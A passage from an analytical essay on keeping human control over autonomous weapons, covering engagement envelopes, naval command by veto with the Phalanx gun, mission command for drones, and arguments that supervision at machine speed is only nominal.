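| Anti-personnel land mine | Virtually unlimited | A few feet each, but often many over a wide area | None | Likely to fail unless users keep it away from civilians and remove it afterwards |
| AMRAAM air-to-air missile | Minutes | About 100 kilometres, high above the ground | Tracks one designated target | Does much better |
| Planned uncrewed submarine hunter | Up to 90 days | Potentially huge stretches of ocean | Unknown, presumably narrow | Somewhere between |

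Cook says the submarine hunter would do better on the test if it checked in with an operator regularly, patrolled a smaller area or had a narrower target profile. He concedes that the test doesn't fix how to score each factor or weigh one against another, which leaves a large grey area that governments would probably exploit. He argues in its defence that the existing laws of war also depend on balancing vague quantities, such as military advantage against harm to civilians.

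### Deciding beforehand, and testing the decision

These tests assume that a commander can judge in advance how a weapon will behave in events too fast or too slow for a person to follow. To help with this, *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive" for autonomous systems, which responsible commanders would draw up with experts and without time pressure. It is modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients set out the treatment they want if they later become unable to decide.

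Before signing, commanders would work with the system during development, exercises and trials. A simulator would slow down fast systems, such as defences against computer attacks, so that commanders could go through each decision. It would speed up slow ones, such as undersea patrols, so that commanders could stay attentive through weeks of near-silence. Devitt presents this as a method and doesn't specify what legal limits a directive must contain. The medical comparison is also imperfect, because a patient signs for their own body, while the people a weapon endangers haven't agreed to the risk.

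Cummings wants to replace the demand for meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". People would certify that the target is lawful and under what conditions. Separately, engineers would have to show that the weapon identifies targets and responds to unexpected events better than people do in similar circumstances. In her view, a Tomahawk aimed at a well-mapped building met that standard, but weapons that had to recognise moving or unfamiliar targets did not. Computer vision in 2019 could fail to recognise a school bus lying on its side, and vehicles on battlefields are often in odd positions. Engineers also lacked a reliable way to predict such errors. To make certification effective, she would end American manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents caused by their weapons.

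American policy requires testing but does not adopt Cummings's standard that weapons outperform people. Paul Scharre, an analyst who annotated the 2023 Pentagon directive for CNAS (2023), notes that testing and related measures once had to "ensure" how a weapon would perform but now need only "provide sufficient confidence", which he calls a softer requirement. It may also be more realistic, because no set of tests can cover everything a weapon will meet, but someone must then decide how much confidence is sufficient.

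### What an envelope does to the number of mistakes

A simple calculation shows how the limits interact. It is illustrative arithmetic and doesn't describe any real weapon. The expected number of wrong engagements is:

**E = λ × A × T × p**

Here λ is the number of non-target objects that appear per square kilometre per hour, A is the area, T is the time the weapon is active, and p is the chance that the weapon mistakes such an object for a target and attacks it.

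Suppose 0.5 non-target objects appear per square kilometre per hour, and the weapon searches 20 square kilometres for two hours. It will come across 20 of them on average. If it wrongly matches 2% of them to its target profile, the expected number of wrong engagements, E, is 0.4, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%. If the commander limits the search to 30 minutes, E falls to 0.1 and the chance to about 10%.

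Cook's three factors are all in the formula. Time is T, discernment lowers p, and geography includes both the size of the area and how many civilians are in it. Because the terms multiply, an empty sea can make up for a long patrol. A cap on the number of engagements, by contrast, limits how many wrong attacks can follow one another but doesn't make the first one unlikely, and an enemy can use up the cap with decoys.

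The percentages depend on the assumptions that objects arrive independently and that p is known and the same for each, which may not hold. A weapon that mistakes one bus for a troop carrier will probably make the same mistake with every identical bus in a convoy of twenty, so the twenty cases are not independent. The value of p comes from tests, and conditions may change after testing, as they have in Ukraine.

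### What the commander cannot foresee

The commander also has to guess λ, and critics object most strongly to this. Boulanin and colleagues describe the central problem of autonomous weapons as that the surroundings trigger the attack, so the user doesn't know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where. A commander might study an empty road all morning and have no way to know that fighting elsewhere will later send families down it. That could raise λ tenfold, to five objects per square kilometre per hour. Even the 30-minute envelope would then have an E of 1, and a 63% chance of at least one wrong engagement.

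Defenders can reply that limits are useful because commanders can't foresee everything. Under the same tenfold surprise, the two-hour envelope would produce four wrong engagements on average instead of one. If the commander had allowed only five square kilometres for ten minutes, the chance of any wrong engagement would be about 8%. Small, short envelopes bound the harm a wrong guess can do. The bound is loose if the guess about λ is very bad, and looser if p is also wrong.

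A shorter time limit also means that the army destroys fewer targets. Suppose tanks appear in the original area at 0.1 per square kilometre per hour and the weapon recognises every one. On average, it would destroy four tanks and make 0.4 wrong attacks in two hours, or destroy one tank and make 0.1 wrong attacks in 30 minutes. Either way, the army makes one wrong attack for every ten tanks destroyed. If it runs four half-hour envelopes in a row to destroy four tanks, without checking in between, the chance of a wrong engagement returns to 33%. A stricter target profile could improve the ratio by lowering p, though it would probably also miss some tanks.

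Shorter envelopes make attacking each tank less risky for civilians only if someone checks the area again before each renewal and keeps the weapon switched off when there are families on the road. These checks take up attention that preset limits were supposed to save. An officer who renews half-hour envelopes for 20 weapons has to make a decision every 90 seconds on average, and may end up approving renewals as mechanically as the officers in Gaza allegedly approved names.

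The drawbacks of a short envelope vary a great deal between weapons. A warship's captain can watch the same stretch of sky as the ship's defences, and few civilians fly low and fast towards a warship, so renewing an envelope is quick and a longer one is less dangerous. The greater risk is that the envelope expires during an attack. A drone searching for vehicles beyond radio range flies where commanders know least about who is on the road, so a long envelope is more dangerous. But nobody can renew the drone's permission, so a short envelope leaves it little time to find anything.

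## The view that a veto or a stop switch is enough

Even if a ship's crew sets careful limits, its weapon may turn towards something nobody planned for, such as a crewed jet that fits the target profile. One answer is to let a person prevent or halt an attack without requiring them to approve it. Defenders think this keeps people in authority without slowing the weapon. They can point to navies, where officers have long acted on their own unless a superior objected.

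People often confuse command by negation, in which a person can forbid a particular action, with on-the-loop monitoring, in which a person can only halt the whole system. During a missile raid, an officer with a veto can spare one aircraft while the ship keeps shooting at missiles, but an officer with only a stop switch must either let the gun fire at the aircraft or turn the gun off.

### Command by negation in the US Navy

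The Navy's system, called the composite warfare commander concept, dates from the late 1970s. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *CWC Revisited* (1986), Captain P. J. Doerr recalls that battle group commanders had concentrated on air strikes and informally left submarines and enemy ships to the carrier. The carrier's captain was busy with flight operations, so junior officers kept track of both threats with little senior guidance. Captain Stuart Landersman wanted experienced officers in charge. The fleet already had a separate commander for defence against aircraft, and Landersman extended the idea to submarines and surface ships.

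The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Maritime Operations* (2018) describes the current practice, in which the senior officer at sea can put separate warfare commanders in charge of air and missile defence, submarines, surface ships and other areas. Each commander then takes the necessary action without delay and keeps the senior officer informed.

Suppose the air defence commander reports to the senior officer that she is about to engage a track coming from the north. If he knows it is a friendly aircraft returning early, he forbids the shot. Otherwise he says nothing and she fires. His silence counts as consent because he has already delegated this kind of action to her and planned the responses with her.

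The same thing happens inside a single ship, where allied navies call it command by veto. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an article in the Australian Army's journal, describes a captain who delegates decisions to a trained warfare officer. The officer states an intention in the captain's presence or over the radio and can assume approval unless the captain countermands it. The captain remains accountable throughout and decides how much to delegate. For example, the officer may answer a challenge from a foreign warship with an authorised reply and tell the captain immediately afterwards.

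Navies adopted this because radar and guided weapons gave captains more information and less time to use it, and no captain can stay alert and well informed around the clock. Doerr expected a war with the Soviet Union to involve attacks by aircraft, ships and submarines over most of the Norwegian Sea. He wrote that fast weapons would cut the time for decisions to tens of minutes, and that "no single brain" could keep detailed control. According to CNA, a research organisation that advises the US Navy, the structure also had to survive losses.

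### Watching a gun that fires by itself

The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that defends a ship against missiles its other defences have failed to stop. NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the US Navy's ships, says such close-in weapons are designed to react faster than people can. General Dynamics' *PHALANX Close In Weapon System* (2024), a manufacturer's brochure, claims that the gun can search for a target, evaluate it, track it, engage it and assess whether it has been destroyed, without a person.

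An operator controls the Phalanx from a panel near the gun or another in the ship's combat information centre. In manual mode, the system identifies a threat and recommends firing, but the operator fires. In automatic mode, the computer chooses the target and fires by itself. According to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, the gun in automatic mode ranks the first six threats at about 9,100 metres and engages at about 3,600 metres.

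If the operator does nothing in automatic mode, the gun fires when a target comes within range. The operator can use an override to break off the engagement, but can't recall rounds already in the air. At its higher rate of fire, the gun shoots 75 rounds a second, so a two-second delay in stopping it means 150 more rounds. At that rate, the full magazine of 1,550 would last about 21 seconds.

On land, the US Army uses the same gun in C-RAM, its defence against rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs. According to the Army's *Weapon Systems 2011*, between 2005 and 2007 it fielded the part that intercepts them. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* explains that when sensors detect an incoming mortar bomb, software predicts its path, ranks the targets, sounds alarms for the soldiers below and cues the gun.

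In 2007 slides, Raytheon, the gun's maker, offered "man-in-the-loop", autonomous or integrated operation. If the operator does nothing, the gun fires in autonomous mode, but in man-in-the-loop mode it doesn't fire and the soldiers depend on the alarm and their shelters. The most obvious reason to hold fire would be a friendly aircraft about to cross the line of fire. The slides also describe ammunition that destroys itself in the air, which protects people on the ground from rounds that miss but doesn't protect such an aircraft.

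The same gun can give its operator a veto or only a stop switch, depending on what the display shows and when. If a ship's panel marks the next target when the gun ranks it, the target still has 5,500 metres to fly before the gun engages. If the target is flying at 300 metres per second, the operator has about 18 seconds to object. An operator who first learns of the target when the gun starts firing can only limit the damage.

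### What a working veto needs

| Condition | Veto over one action | Stop switch |
|---|---|---|
| Something to see | The next target and the reasons for choosing it | Signs that the system is making errors |
| Time | A veto window long enough to check the target and object | A halt delay short enough to prevent most of the harm |
| A working link | Carries the system's intention to the person and the objection back | Carries the system's status and the order to stop |
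| Authority | The right to refuse an engagement without punishment for a reasonable mistake | The right to halt the whole defence on the same terms |
| A safe state | The system leaves that target alone and continues | The system stops without creating a worse danger |

Some weapons can be vetoed only before launch. CNAS (2021) describes "fire-and-forget" munitions, which complete an attack by themselves after a person fires them. If such a weapon has no way to abort, an officer who recognises a mistake while it is in flight can't stop it.

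Command by negation depends on a working communications link. If an officer approves of an action and says nothing, the subordinate hears the same silence as if the radio had failed. Schaub (2017), a US Army major, criticises the Navy's system in *Mission Command and the United States Navy* partly because it needs constant communication and a superior who knows more than the subordinate. He also claims that it requires subordinates to seek approval, which is hard to square with a doctrine that tells them to act without delay. But he is right about the link, because when it fails the subordinate can still act and the superior can no longer object.

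The last two conditions in the table are hardest to meet on a ship under attack. A drone looking for trucks can usually stop attacking and fly home, but stopping a ship's gun doesn't stop an approaching missile. An officer who is unsure about a target therefore has a strong reason not to use the switch, even without any fear of punishment. Vetoing one target is safer than switching off the whole defence, but the officer still risks the ship if that target is a missile.

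### What happens when nobody acts

An officer who does nothing prevents an attack if the system needs the officer's consent, but permits it if the officer has only a veto. This difference matters most when the officer has too much to do.

Suppose a system proposes 100 engagements during a long battle: 95 against real missiles and five that are mistakes. The officer catches 80% of the mistakes in the proposals they examine and never rejects a real missile. These numbers are invented, and the results are averages.

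| What the officer examines | Rule | Missiles engaged | Mistaken engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | Consent | 95 | 1 |
| All 100 | Negation | 95 | 1 |
| 60 at random | Consent | 57 | 0.6 |
| 60 at random | Negation | 95 | 2.6 |
| The 60 most doubtful, including all five mistakes | Consent | 55 | 1 |
| The 60 most doubtful, including all five mistakes | Negation | 95 | 1 |

If the officer has time to examine everything, the choice of rule makes no difference. If the officer can examine only 60 at random, the other 40 contain 38 missiles and two mistakes. The weapon engages none of these 40 under the consent rule and all of them under the negation rule.

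Whether negation is better then depends on the consequences of the missed engagements. If 38 missiles get through, the ship will probably sink, so its captain has good reason to accept two more mistakes. If the targets are trucks, the attackers can often wait until the officer has time to check them, and the two extra mistakes may kill people for little gain. Negation also becomes less worthwhile as the system becomes less accurate. If one proposal in 20 is mistaken, negation adds 19 correct engagements for each extra mistake, but if one in ten is mistaken, it adds only nine.

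In practice, the gap between the rules may be smaller. An overloaded officer may start approving proposals without looking at them, as officers allegedly did in Gaza, and requiring consent then lets through many of the same mistakes as a veto. The table also assumes that officers catch mistakes equally well under both rules. Laboratory studies discussed later test this assumption.

### The case for the veto

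The last two rows of the table show the best case for negation. If the system correctly flags doubtful identifications for the officer, it engages all 95 missiles under negation with no more mistakes than under consent. But if it classifies an airliner as a missile with high confidence, the airliner will be among the 40 tracks that nobody examines.

Supporters also say that a veto adds no delay to correct engagements. That is true if the weapon has to wait anyway, for example until a missile comes within the gun's range, and the officer can see the intended target during that wait. But if the weapon is ready to fire and waits five seconds for an objection, every correct engagement takes five seconds longer. The designers can remove the wait, but then the officer may get no chance to object.

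Finally, supporters can cite decades of experience. Doerr writes that Pacific Fleet exercises in 1981, 1983 and 1985 validated the Navy's concept, although he admits that the Navy had rarely tried it in realistic conditions. *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (Saxon, 2016) cites an estimate that at least 30 countries have defensive systems that act by themselves under human supervision. This experience shows that navies and armies find both arrangements useful, but it is weaker evidence that an officer can supervise a machine as well as a captain supervises an officer.

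### How far a machine resembles a subordinate

In naval practice, the subordinate is a trained officer whom the captain trusts and who shares the captain's understanding of the fight. If the captain asks why she wants to engage a particular aircraft, she can say that it ignored two radio calls and turned towards the ship. She can also doubt her own order and hold fire if she hears a distress call just before firing, even though nobody wrote an exception for it.

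The officer is therefore a second person who may catch a mistake. Suppose that when the ship's computer identifies the wrong target, the officer notices four times out of five, and the captain notices half of the mistakes she misses. One mistake in ten then gets through. If the computer fires without her and the captain is as alert as before, five in ten get through. The exact figures depend on the two noticing different things, but removing her takes away one of the two checks.

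The analogy also applies to fewer cases than it seems to. Doerr was writing about decisions made over tens of minutes, while a close-in gun works in seconds. Navies have also mostly used command by negation for defence. Gillespie, Lesher and colleagues (1992), in *Composite Warfare and The Amphibians*, call the Navy's concept tactically defensive and note that the original commanders' titles all began with "anti". The Navy had by then added a commander for air strikes, so it does delegate some attacks. But *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto* reports that a captain never delegates the use of strike weapons to a warfare officer. Such strikes rarely have to be decided as quickly as defensive fire.

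Defenders can reply that an automatic defence such as Phalanx doesn't need a subordinate's wisdom, because its job is much narrower than planning a battle. Engineers can test its software against thousands of simulated missiles, which isn't possible with a lieutenant, and the software doesn't get tired. People may also think less in combat than the comparison suggests. Saxon observes that armies train soldiers to carry out basic combat tasks by instinct, and a warfare officer who follows a planned response in a few seconds may have little time for doubt. Machines also have an advantage when a commander uses the veto often. Schaub warns that subordinates who feel micromanaged lose the confidence to act, and overruling a computer carries no such risk.

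This is a good reply for a gun that shoots at missiles over open water. Tests are less reassuring for a weapon that works with many other systems because, as Saxon notes, software can fail when systems interact poorly, even if no part has broken. He wants designers to slow autonomous weapons enough for people to reason about what the weapons are doing. That would suit a weapon that hunts for vehicles, but it would take away the speed that makes a warship's gun useful.

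The job can also expand. The Phalanx began as a defence against missiles, and its makers later adapted it to shoot at helicopters and small boats, which carry people and can look like civilian craft. RTX's *Last line of defense* describes the newer version's infrared sensor and control stations, where operators can see and identify a target before the gun engages it.

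## The view that machines can be led by mission command

To veto an action, a superior has to hear about it in time. Armies couldn't count on that before radio, so some adopted mission command and trained officers to act on the purpose of an order when they couldn't reach their superiors. Some military writers want to lead autonomous weapons the same way, with a commander who also sets an acceptable level of risk and answers for the result.

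### Why armies adopted it

Mission command developed in the Prussian army. Stahel, in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, traces it to an 1858 order in which the country's new regent told generals to stop intervening too early in their subordinates' work. Breech-loading rifles had made battlefields much deadlier and were forcing infantry out of dense columns into smaller groups, whose junior officers had to decide more for themselves. The army wrote the principle into its field manual in 1888. Critics wanted fixed procedures because they doubted that an army could concentrate its fire if every officer improvised.

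The U.S. Army doctrine manual *ADP 6-0* (2019) gives similar reasons for mission command. No one person knows enough to make every important decision in a battle, or could make them all fast enough, and officers on the spot often understand events better than their superiors do. One of the manual's examples is the invasion of Sicily in 1943, when high winds scattered American paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups cut communication lines, blocked roads and ambushed enemy troops without waiting to regroup, and German commanders greatly overestimated how many paratroopers there were.

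The manual sets out seven principles.

| Principle | What it asks of people |
|---|---|
| Competence | Train until they can do their tasks, so that commanders can judge how much freedom to give them |
| Mutual trust | Rely on each other because of what they have done together |
| Shared understanding | See the situation, the problem and the purpose in much the same way |
| Commander's intent | State the purpose and the desired result briefly |
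| Mission orders | Say what to achieve and leave the method to the subordinate |
| Disciplined initiative | Follow the order until it no longer fits, then act to achieve the intent |
| Risk acceptance | Weigh the dangers against the benefit and accept some of them |

Disciplined initiative is a duty as well as a freedom. Subordinates who can't reach their commander, or who have little time to seize an opportunity, must depart from their orders if they can do so within the commander's intent. Commanders remain responsible for their subordinates' actions.

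Mission command saves time because subordinates don't have to ask as often, and armies tend to use it less when asking is easy. Stahel cites the historian Marco Sigg, who studied three German divisions in the Second World War and found little independent action at the lower levels. Sigg attributed this partly to better communications, which let senior officers direct their subordinates closely. Air University's *Mission Command* describes a modern version of the problem, in which senior leaders with live data from the battlefield feel compelled to intervene. When a drone loses its radio link, its commander can no longer direct it, just as a nineteenth-century general could not closely direct distant troops.

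### How its defenders apply it to weapons

*The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Michael, 2020) makes the most direct case for leading machines by mission command. Michael, a US Air Force major, distinguishes weapons on a short tether, which work closely with a person, from weapons on a long tether, which operate with little oversight. Programmers would give a long-tethered weapon its mission orders, the commander's intent, the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. The commander would decide how much initiative to allow the weapon based on the risk. Michael thinks commanders already face the same basic problem of balancing control against trust when they lead people.

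Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, divides the work in a similar way without using the term mission command. Miller, a US Army lawyer, points out that commanders don't control every pull of a trigger. They control the operation as a whole, and the law makes them responsible for how their forces behave. He therefore defines meaningful human control as the control a commander needs in order to command responsibly. Designers must ensure that commanders can do three things:

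1. Understand what the weapon can and can't do, and explain this to their forces.
2. Limit, at a minimum, when and where it operates.
3. Investigate effectively why it did something unexpected.

Miller imagines an anti-tank weapon that mistakes other things for tanks slightly more often than a person would. Its commander could confine it to stretches of road far from towns, use it when there is little civilian traffic, and set up roadblocks to keep civilians out. She could then send her helicopters to the towns, where she needs pilots to tell fighters from civilians. If she used the weapon closer to a town, she might also need a no-strike list or a human supervisor.

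Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, wants the Pentagon to state exactly what people must do before they release an autonomous weapon. The monograph, which the US Army War College published, has four "pillars":

- *Certification.* One organisation would be in charge of doctrine and training, and operators would earn a formal qualification, partly by handling simulated missions.
- *Authority.* If a trained and certified staff planned a lawful attack, that would count as the "appropriate" human judgement that Pentagon policy requires. A division or joint task force might control weapons that operate deep in enemy territory, while brigades or even battalions could release less controversial ones.
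- *Restrictions.* The Pentagon could forbid attacks on people, or on wheeled vehicles that look like civilian ones. For each mission, staffs would also complete a checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas, types of target and how long the weapon may go without human contact.
- *Accountability.* Units would report unintended attacks and investigate them with technical experts. The Pentagon might keep a database of mishaps like the one it has for aviation.

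These would be useful duties for commanders and staffs. But Deveraux also wants to redefine the loop to include everything from design to use, so that a weapon could never be outside human control. Careful and reckless releases would then both count as being under human control, though his checklist might still distinguish them.

In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) warn that growing autonomy can erode people's part in military decisions. As a remedy, they propose in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026) to build the commander's intent into the software. They think asking a person to approve a strike comes too late if software has already positioned the forces and ranked the targets. Instead, engineers would translate the intent into constraints and weights that affect every decision the system makes.

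Annett and Giordano's model sorts a system's behaviour by how often it changes, as a sound can be sorted into low and high notes. A(f) is the behaviour at each frequency f. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each part of it, and the result, S(f), is what the system does. The weights preserve slow-changing elements, such as the purpose of the mission, and strengthen or weaken quick reactions to suit the situation. They don't explain how to measure the frequency of a decision such as holding fire, so the model is closer to an analogy than a design.

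In *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control*, Bunker (2020) asks how well armed robotic systems fit mission command. In a passage quoted on the website of AUSA, the US Army's professional association, he writes that the doctrine is "solely focused on humans waging war". He wants a full review of how it would work with machines.

### Refugees on the road

Suppose a commander wants to keep enemy reinforcements from reaching a bridge before dawn. She orders a lieutenant with an anti-tank team to stop vehicles on one road to the bridge, and gives a group of armed drones the same task on another. At three in the morning, refugees in buses, trucks and farm vehicles start using both roads. Neither the lieutenant nor the drones can contact her.

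The order didn't mention refugees, but the lieutenant knows that his commander wants to protect the bridge, not kill refugees. He lets the buses pass, keeps watching for tanks, and perhaps sends them down a side track. Whether the drones also spare the buses depends on how many of the seven principles of mission command have an equivalent in machines.

*Competence* carries over best, because engineers can test how well the drones recognise military trucks. But the refugees change what the test results mean. Suppose the drones flag 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flag 5% of civilian ones. At first, nine in ten vehicles on the road are military, so more than 99% of flagged vehicles are too. After the refugees arrive, only one vehicle in 20 is military, and half of the flagged vehicles are civilian. Attacking every flagged vehicle is now indefensible, even though the drones recognise vehicles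 as well as before.

*Mission orders* and *risk acceptance* have partial counterparts in machines. The commander can specify a result, some constraints, and a minimum confidence of, say, 99% that a target is military. The flagged vehicles meet that standard before the refugees arrive and fall far below it afterwards, but the software has to detect the change in traffic. It could, because the share of vehicles it flags would drop from 86% to under 10%, and a designer could program the drones to hold fire after such a drop. But the designer would have to think of this beforehand, while the lieutenant needed no such instruction.

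*Commander's intent* is harder to transfer, partly because officers keep it short. Under Army doctrine, an intent longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long, and orders shouldn't repeat what people commonly understand. Subordinates fill in the rest from *shared understanding*. Programmers would have to write down this unstated knowledge or train the system to infer it, and the commander would need evidence that they had succeeded. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, holds that systems can't yet interpret intent accurately.

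Annett and Giordano's weights don't solve this problem by themselves. The refugees' arrival is a sudden change, while the reason to spare them is part of a lasting purpose. Sorting behaviour by speed isn't enough for the drones to identify which quick reaction would serve that purpose.

*Mutual trust* carries over only from commander to machine. Commanders can learn to rely on a machine through experience, and Michael cites a survey that supports this. The soldiers surveyed, who direct air strikes, considered drones riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft, but those who had worked with drones were more likely to prefer them. A drone can't trust its commander. This may matter less than it seems, because soldiers need that trust partly to be confident that their commander will support their decisions, and a drone doesn't need such support because it has no career to protect.

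In C4ISRNET's *One key to artificial intelligence on the battlefield* (2019), Ben Jensen, a professor at the Marine Corps University, called mission command "a management of trust" and asked whether handing choices to algorithms was incompatible with it. The Lieber Institute's *Mission Command Responsibility* (2025), by the legal scholar Samuel White, suggests why it might be. White argues that commanders have to know their subordinates well enough to decide who needs close supervision. An Australian inquiry into alleged war crimes in Afghanistan cited mission command when explaining why senior officers had not supervised patrols in detail. White objects that commanders who delegate decisions are still accountable for them. By that standard, a commander who didn't understand her drones couldn't use her trust in them as an excuse.

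The gap is widest for *disciplined initiative*. Deveraux reads the Pentagon's rule for weapons that can't finish within their limits as also stopping them from changing their mission or continuing under a "broader intent". A weapon that can't reach a person for new guidance must return to base or destroy itself. When an order no longer fits and the commander is out of reach, American doctrine requires a lieutenant to act on the broader intent, which American policy forbids a machine to do. In *Disciplined Disobedience*, Mac Gillavry, Stříbrný and Macháč (2026) even favour a stronger form of initiative for junior leaders in operations where the enemy contests the airwaves.

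There are good reasons to be stricter with machines. Even people can take initiative too far. Stahel describes senior German officers in the Second World War who justified their own plans by claiming to follow orders "to destroy the enemy". A machine might also carry out an order in a way that would horrify the commander. For example, a machine ordered to stop vehicles on a road might block the road by setting a bus on fire.

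A designer could let the drones use their initiative to hold fire when the order permits an attack, but never to attack something outside their limits. This would protect the refugees if the drones recognised them. It would also give the enemy a reason to drive its tanks among the buses, and it would work badly for a warship under missile attack.

### Whether more capable AI narrows the gap

Software that could interpret both an order and a scene might spare the refugees without a rule written for them. Deveraux sees no technological reason machines couldn't recognise the typical actions of a fighter, and he expects them eventually to handle the subtleties of surrender too. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a US Defense Department centre in Hawaii, argues that following rules is different from exercising judgement, and that ethical conduct in war can't be reduced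 to technical compliance. If so, better compliance alone would not give machines judgement.

These are a forecast and a philosophical argument, and neither shows how a current system would behave on the road. A better test would be to give software and trained officers the same orders, change the situation in ways neither had prepared for, and compare their decisions. The results would need to include the worst decisions as well as the average, because one attack on a bus could outweigh many good decisions.

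Greater capability could also make a weapon harder for its commander to understand. Deveraux warns that a system's actions may become harder to explain as the technology advances, and that policy may have to rely more on checking those actions afterwards. Miller considers explanations essential. If investigators can't find out why a weapon did something unforeseen, he thinks its commander will probably have to restrict its use severely or stop using it. An advanced drone might therefore interpret its orders well and still fail Miller's test of control.

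### Leadership or a wide envelope

Most of these proposals would fit inside an engagement envelope. Miller's limits on time and place, Deveraux's checklist and the 99% threshold are all restrictions that people set before they release the weapon. The training, release authority and investigations apply to people, who would need them whether or not the arrangement was called mission command. The label may even do harm if an officer who hears that a weapon "understands her intent" decides she can set looser limits.

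Mission command would add something if the purpose of an order changed what the drones did within their limits. Suppose a military truck meets every condition for an attack but is driving away from the bridge, and no one thought to include direction in the target profile. An envelope would allow the drones to destroy it, but drones that acted on the commander's purpose might save their weapons for the reinforcements.

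But the commander would then be relying on software to judge a case that nobody had specified. During training, she can ask a lieutenant what he would do if the trucks turned round or refugees appeared, and correct him if she doesn't like the answer. She could test the drones on the same situations in a simulator, but people disagree about whether the results would predict the drones' behaviour in an unforeseen situation as well as the lieutenant's answers predict his.

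## The view that supervision at machine speed is control in name only

Sceptics say that a person has only nominal authority over a weapon if they can't understand what it is doing in time to intervene.

Human Rights Watch raised this worry about C-RAM, a US Army gun that shoots down mortar bombs, quoting Peter W. Singer, a writer on military robotics. According to Singer, people control the gun mainly when they program it. Once it is running, the operator has half a second to override a decision, and few operators will challenge what they take to be the machine's better judgement. An Army publication describes an operator certifying each target, but the operator would have to do this almost instantly because the mortar bomb is already in the air. If Singer is right, it makes little difference whether the soldier approves each shot or supervises the gun with the power to override it. A later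 section examines a similar argument by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts about air defences in general.

People who accept this argument disagree about what to do. Critics of autonomous weapons want to restrict them, while some advocates of speed want armed forces to stop pretending that anyone supervises the weapons.

### Critics who would restrict the weapons

Sharkey argues against hurried approval mostly because of how people reason under pressure. Elke Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, adds that supervisors know too little and have too little time.

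To notice that a system is going wrong, supervisors need a mental model of how it normally behaves, which they build through experience. But engineers keep updating and retuning AI software, so an operator's experience may be of a version that no longer exists. Schwarz also argues that an operator who gets a doubtful order from a commander may know that commander's training and prejudices and can weigh the order accordingly, but is unlikely to know anything comparable about the data behind a program's recommendation.

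Schwarz cites Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1960 that if a machine works faster than people can follow, "we may not know until too late, when to turn it off". She doubts that anyone can keep enough control over AI-enabled weapons to make a morally meaningful decision, but she still values meaningful human control as a legal standard that could hold back the drive for autonomy. The ICRC's 2018 blog post *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, which isn't the organisation's official position, makes the same case in such similar words that it adds no independent support.

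Lack of time and lack of knowledge don't always go together. A gun defending a ship leaves its crew almost no time, but its job is narrow and they can learn how it behaves. With software that lists suspects, commanders could give an officer hours to review each name, but the officer may have no way to see why the software chose it. Extra time then helps only if the officer has other evidence to check.

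Human Rights Watch (2025) told delegates at UN talks that absolute human control isn't necessary, but that people should exercise control at the time of the attack. It argued that a kill switch is meaningful only if the operator has time to use it, and that the value of preset limits depends on their quality and on how long before the attack someone set them. It also distrusts proposals to confine autonomous weapons to empty places. Supporters of cluster munitions often said armies could safely use them against tanks in a desert, but armies then repeatedly used them in towns. This is a good reason to doubt that armies will keep to such limits, but it doesn't show that the limits would fail if armies kept to them.

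### Advocates of speed who would drop the pretence

The contributor to The Cipher Brief also thinks some supervision exists "in name only", arguing that a reviewer who redoes the machine's work removes much of the reason for using it, while one who doesn't may add little. The contributor compares hurried reviewers with Microsoft's "digital escorts". Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain American government computer systems, and hired people in the United States to enter the engineers' changes. The escorts often didn't understand what they were entering, and that kind of review delays the work without making it safer.

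The dilemma is less severe than it sounds, because checking an answer can take much less work than producing it. An officer could compare a hundred proposed targets with a map of hospitals without repeating the analysis that produced them. The contributor accepts that quick checks are valuable because they catch obvious errors, but these checks can't show that the machine's reasoning was sound.

The contributor's main evidence comes from computer security. An industry tracker called the Zero Day Clock measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack that exploits it. That time fell to a month in 2025 and to a day in 2026, and the tracker projects a minute by 2028. An hour spent reviewing a repair uses about 4% of the available time if attackers take a day, but the review would end long after an attack that came within a minute.

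These figures are weak evidence about decisions to kill people, because engineers can often reverse a bad software repair. The contributor wants rules that separate reversible actions from irreversible ones, and warns against rushing to full autonomy in lethal decisions because most of the systems now in use or under consideration lack the test evidence to justify trusting them. The contributor proposes either making each human review genuine, by slowing the system or narrowing its job, or admitting that the system is autonomous and designing its controls accordingly. Responsibility would then fall more heavily on the developers, testers, commanders and policymakers who decided what the system could do.

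The two camps therefore disagree less about lethal weapons than their conclusions suggest. Both reject relying on a reviewer who can't review the system's decisions, and many critics would welcome the contributor's first option, which is to slow the system down.

### What "meaningful" requires

Article 36, a British campaign group, popularised the term "meaningful human control" in a briefing paper for a UN meeting in 2014. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, points out that states can support the term without agreeing on anything specific. One state might take it to mean that an informed person approves every action, another that an operator can veto the weapon's actions, and a third that people wrote its program.

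Crootof, a legal scholar, thinks the vagueness is useful because states often agree on a principle first and work out its meaning later. But she would reject any definition that increased the danger to soldiers or civilians for the sake of more control. Her example is a definition from Sharkey's committee that requires full awareness of the target area and a way to abort the attack quickly. She quotes Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's reply that people have fired at places they couldn't fully observe since the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. That is a fair objection to applying the definition to every weapon. But a weapon that picks a target an hour after activation needs closer control than a rock thrown at a chosen target, because much more can change in an hour than in the few seconds the rock is in the air.

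A more detailed definition comes from Roff, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 paper written with Richard Moyes of Article 36. They start from two premises: that machines shouldn't apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a button when a computer prompts them, without understanding why, isn't in control. They then list four elements:

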